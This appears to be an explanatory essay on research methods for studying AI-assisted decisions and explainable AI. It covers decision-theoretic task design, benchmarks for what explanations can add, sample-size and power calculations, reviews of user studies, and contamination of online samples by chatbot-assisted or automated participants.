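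Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, this one has an 80% chance of being late, and the participant should not book it. If only 10% are late, the chance is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%, and the participant should ignore the prediction and book. Two sensible people, one assuming the first rate and the other the second, will make opposite choices, and the researchers will mark one of them wrong. Displaying the AI's confidence would solve the problem only if participants knew that it meant the probability that this particular prediction was right.

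The comparison between the groups is still valid. If the researchers assigned people at random, they have shown that explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often. That is not enough to show that people relied on the AI too much, because the researchers never gave participants a way to work out how much they should rely on it.

When participants do have all the information, researchers can ask where they went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possibilities. Someone who books too many flights may have started with a false idea of how common delays are (prior loss), misread the display (receiver loss), or given the AI's prediction the wrong weight (updating loss). The person may also have judged the probability correctly and then chosen the worse action (optimization loss).

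Asking people for a probability as well as a decision helps separate errors of judgement from errors of choice, as long as the payment rewards honest answers. One suitable penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability r and the outcome, which is 1 for a delay and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes the chance of delay is q expects a penalty of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is smallest when r equals q. If the penalty were the absolute difference, someone who believed the chance was 30% would expect to lose 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r, and would do best to report zero. A researcher who treated that report as the person's belief would wrongly conclude that they were certain there would be no delay.

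Full information doesn't fix a task that measures the wrong thing. In another of their examples, participants see an election forecast, decide whether to vote, and earn 25 cents if their candidate wins a simulated election that ignores their vote. Voting costs nothing and doesn't affect the result, so neither choice is better. If the researchers charged for voting and explained the simulation, participants would do best never to vote, and the experiment would measure confusion instead of political engagement.

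### How often experiments meet the standard

Hullman and colleagues applied their definition to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Seven studies covered only questions for which the researchers had no right answer, such as perceived fairness or taste in music. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of these 39, seven gave participants enough information in every condition and three did so in some conditions, so at most 10 (26%) could support such conclusions.

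Another 25 did not give enough information, and four described their instructions too vaguely to tell. The share that fell short is therefore between 64% and 74%, a slightly milder result than the paper's statement that it was over 70% "at best". Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyze their answers. Fourteen paid everyone a flat rate, which gives participants no indication of how to weigh one kind of error against another.

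These counts involve some judgement, because two of the paper's authors divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult cases. The sample also predates studies of modern chatbots. Some results are easier to interpret. In the maze experiments, people who saw the highlighted path could tell from the screen alone when a suggestion was wrong, so accepting a wrong suggestion was a mistake unless they had reasonably decided that checking was not worth the effort.

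### Real users don't get instructions like these

Hullman and colleagues argue that withholding scores and probabilities from participants doesn't make an experiment more realistic, even though real loan officers don't receive a table of them with each application. Someone booking a real flight has a reason to arrive on time and may know the route, but an online participant considering an imaginary flight lacks both and must guess what the researcher will count as a good choice. Participants will guess differently, and the researcher cannot tell their guesses from their errors.

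Experts bring the missing knowledge with them, but an experiment with experts also tests whether that knowledge matches the researcher's data. A mismatch may be one reason the effect of the model's score reversed between the two fraud-detection studies. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each person's own judgement before they see the AI's advice, so that researchers can study how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's, given how reliable each one is.

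This reply is convincing when researchers claim that people are biased. It matters less to a bank that only wants to know whether its officers make fewer bad loans with a new tool. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised comparison can show such an effect even if participants never learned the scoring rule. Giving participants more detailed instructions would not establish whether the effect carries over from the experiment to the bank.

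### How much an explanation could help

An experiment in which explanations make no difference can also be read in several ways: the explanations may have been bad, people may have ignored good ones, or the task may have left no room for improvement. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman says the field has never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose choosing a specific decision and calculating in advance how much anyone could gain from an explanation.

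They compare people with an imaginary rational user who knows exactly how the information on the screen relates to the right answer. Suppose 80 of the bank's 100 applicants would repay, and each correct decision earns one point. A rational user who knew only the repayment rate would approve everyone and score 80. If using the application forms perfectly would raise that score to 90, the forms are worth 10 points, and no officer with the same information could be expected to beat 90.

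Suppose the officers score 84 without explanations, and their decisions contain no further clues that a rational user could exploit. An explanation can add at most 6 points, so one that raises their score to 86 has provided a third of the possible gain. If perfect use of the forms would score only 85, an explanation could add at most one point, and the bank should not conclude much from an experiment that finds no benefit.

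The rational user gains nothing from the explanation, because a program computes it from the input and the model's output, and this user already makes perfect use of both. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations can help only people who fall short of this ideal, for instance by drawing their attention to something on the form that they would have overlooked.

Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyze two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left plenty of room for improvement. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8, but random heatmaps also raised it by 7. The content of the real heatmaps therefore accounts for at most about 3 of the 10 points, and even that difference may be due to chance.

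In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about two points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions had not already captured. They say their method would have predicted this result, but they already knew the result when they did the calculation. Publishing predictions before the next experiment would be a fairer test.

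The benchmark is also hard to calculate for text and images. Every hotel review is different, so if each one is treated as a separate signal, the benchmark can reach 100% by matching each review to its known answer. Guo and colleagues group similar inputs and check the results on cases they set aside. But their reported figures for hotel reviews still imply a benchmark near 100%, which seems high for a task that depends on spotting lies. If the true limit is lower, people came closer to it than the analysis suggests.

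A third demonstration shows how the benchmark can distinguish a poor tool from poor use of a tool. The task was to decide from a model's most important features whether its training data had included toxic comments. The rational user needed only three features to get nearly all of the available benefit. A language model standing in for a human auditor gained 2 percentage points from three features and 4 points from five, far less than the rational user gained. The features evidently contained information that the language model failed to use, although a person might have used it better or worse.

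None of this measures faithfulness. The useful but false heatmap that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would score very well.

### What reviews of the literature found

Many papers about explanations contain no human evidence to interpret. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 contained a phrase suggesting that people had tested a method or commented on it. The team excluded 16 off-topic papers, read the rest, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

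That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "120 participants". Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analyzed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. Smith, a member of Suh's team, says in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the research that identifying papers with human evaluators quickly gets messy.

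Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five tested a method with users. The two reviews counted different kinds of paper, so it remains unclear how common human testing is, though it appears to be the exception in both.

Of the papers that Suh and colleagues read in full, 237 were on topic, and 109 of those had no human study despite using phrases such as "user feedback". Some of the 109 described their method as explainable by design, and others only compared their method's output with labels people had written earlier. Many of the human studies simply asked people whether a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that was obviously worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not report how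 many people took part.

Pičulin and colleagues report that most user studies lack a baseline, placebo explanations, reproducible methods or a discussion of limitations, and that their participants and tasks differ from those in real applications. A high score in such a study may have nothing to do with the explanation, and may not hold for real users.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding, and on trust and usability. The mixed results may mean that some explanations work and others don't. But the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and measures, and results from small studies can vary by chance.

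### How many people and how many answers

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman examined 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of these, 88% gave no reason for their number of participants. Among the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation of how many observations a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

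By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. For two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Telling an accuracy of 60% from one of 65% requires n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 judgements per group.

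When each person gives 20 answers, those answers are not independent, because someone who is good at the task tends to get many of them right. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, researchers need 2.9 times as many judgements (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1) as they would if all answers were independent. This raises the requirement from 74 people per group to 213, who would give about 4,260 judgements.

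With only 20 people per group, the 400 answers carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. The chance of detecting the five-point difference falls to about 14%, so a study that finds no significant difference is very weak evidence that the explanation doesn't help. At this size, a difference has to exceed about 11 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true effect. If researchers publish mostly significant results, the literature will make explanations look much more effective than they are.

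A study needs fewer people if each works both with and without explanations, though this risks practice effects. But adding people can't make up for having too few questions. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by five points on average, but the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with a million participants, the average effect over 20 questions would have a standard error of about 3.4 points (15/√20). The 95% interval for the effect on questions of this kind would then extend about 6.6 points in each direction, and could easily include zero. This is a particular problem for studies of how people handle an AI's errors, because they may include only a few. In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, for example, the AI was wrong on only four puzzles.

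Peters and Carman also found that 68% of the papers stated conclusions about people or users in general, and that most of these gave no reason for their sample size. The 68% figure partly reflects writing style, because they counted a paper as generalizing if it made even one such claim, including when it qualified its conclusions elsewhere. For example, they suggest changing one paper's statement that users "tend to favor" certain explanations to "tended to favor".

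They found no evidence that the papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, but that finding is fragile. In the quantitative studies, the relationship between sample size and breadth of conclusions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061), and it was significant when they left out papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). A large sample is also not enough to justify a broad conclusion, because a study of a thousand crowdworkers can estimate precisely how crowdworkers respond to a heatmap and still reveal little about how neurosurgeons would. Of the 152 papers that studied only lay users, 107 contained no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background, which can change how people respond to explanations.

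### Participants who answer with AI

All these calculations assume that a person gave each answer. Since late 2022, online participants have been able to ask a chatbot for answers, and software agents can now complete whole surveys alone. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* that agents' ability to complete surveys does not show how often they do so.

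According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Gordon and colleagues found signs of automated answers in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they found such signs in about 16% of 400 responses. Most of the flagged answers were poor, while the chatbots the team tested on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure, so the flagged answers probably came from older kinds of scripts rather than chatbots.

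The survey company Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and made the detection tool. The tool correctly classified 125 automated and 124 human responses in a test, but the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check it. A test on known agents also cannot show how many unfamiliar ones the tool would miss.

People who consult a chatbot during a study are harder to count. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them with the same people's Prolific records. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of them, with no clear rise over time. Although 68% of participants had used it for at least one submission, 21 people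 accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

These people had completed about 1,750 submissions each, so they had many opportunities to use ChatGPT at least once. Self-reported use was much lower in a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, where 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Others received lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so that nobody could tell which ones applied to them. Adding a statement about AI use raised the average count by 0.14, which implies that 14% had used it. The small difference between the two methods suggests that embarrassment was not the main reason for the low figures. People may have forgotten a few occasions among hundreds of studies, or the 408 heavy users may not be typical.

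The 1% estimate could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues had no records from other AI services, which about three quarters of the 408 also used more than once a month. It could also be too high, because everyone in the group used ChatGPT regularly. The estimate is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. Many experiments in which people read explanations or reasoning traces are of this kind. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work.

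The choice of platform can matter even more. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2025. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted text as often as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent record of who had used AI, so these are suspected cases, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

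The suspected AI users differed from the other participants on six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones and privacy. They also did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% correct, against 91%), which chatbots answered easily. But 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the other 153 participants. These comparisons are therefore largely between two platforms, and cannot show how AI changed anyone's answers. Careless clicking would explain the comprehension scores at least as well as AI use would.

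Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but they had flagged only four of 50 without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for nearly all AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke a clear ban on AI and had received a payment decision. They recommend tracking people across studies, since a few account for most of the AI assistance, and checking ratings and multiple-choice answers as well as free text.

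Participants using AI for a few answers will usually do little harm to a comparison between groups. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as expected if the assisted answers showed no effect. Researchers could compensate with about 23% more participants. The harm is greater if one group uses AI more than the other, perhaps because its explanations are longer and more tiring to read. The study would then report a difference between people and chatbots as an effect of the explanations.

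Annotators who copy answers from a chatbot can also corrupt the human labels that researchers use to check an LLM judge. Suppose a judge agrees with 80% of the labels people write themselves and with all of the copied ones. The measured agreement is 80.2% if 1% of the labels are copied and 96.8% if 84% are. In the second case, the judge appears to match human opinion almost perfectly because most of the labels came from another model.
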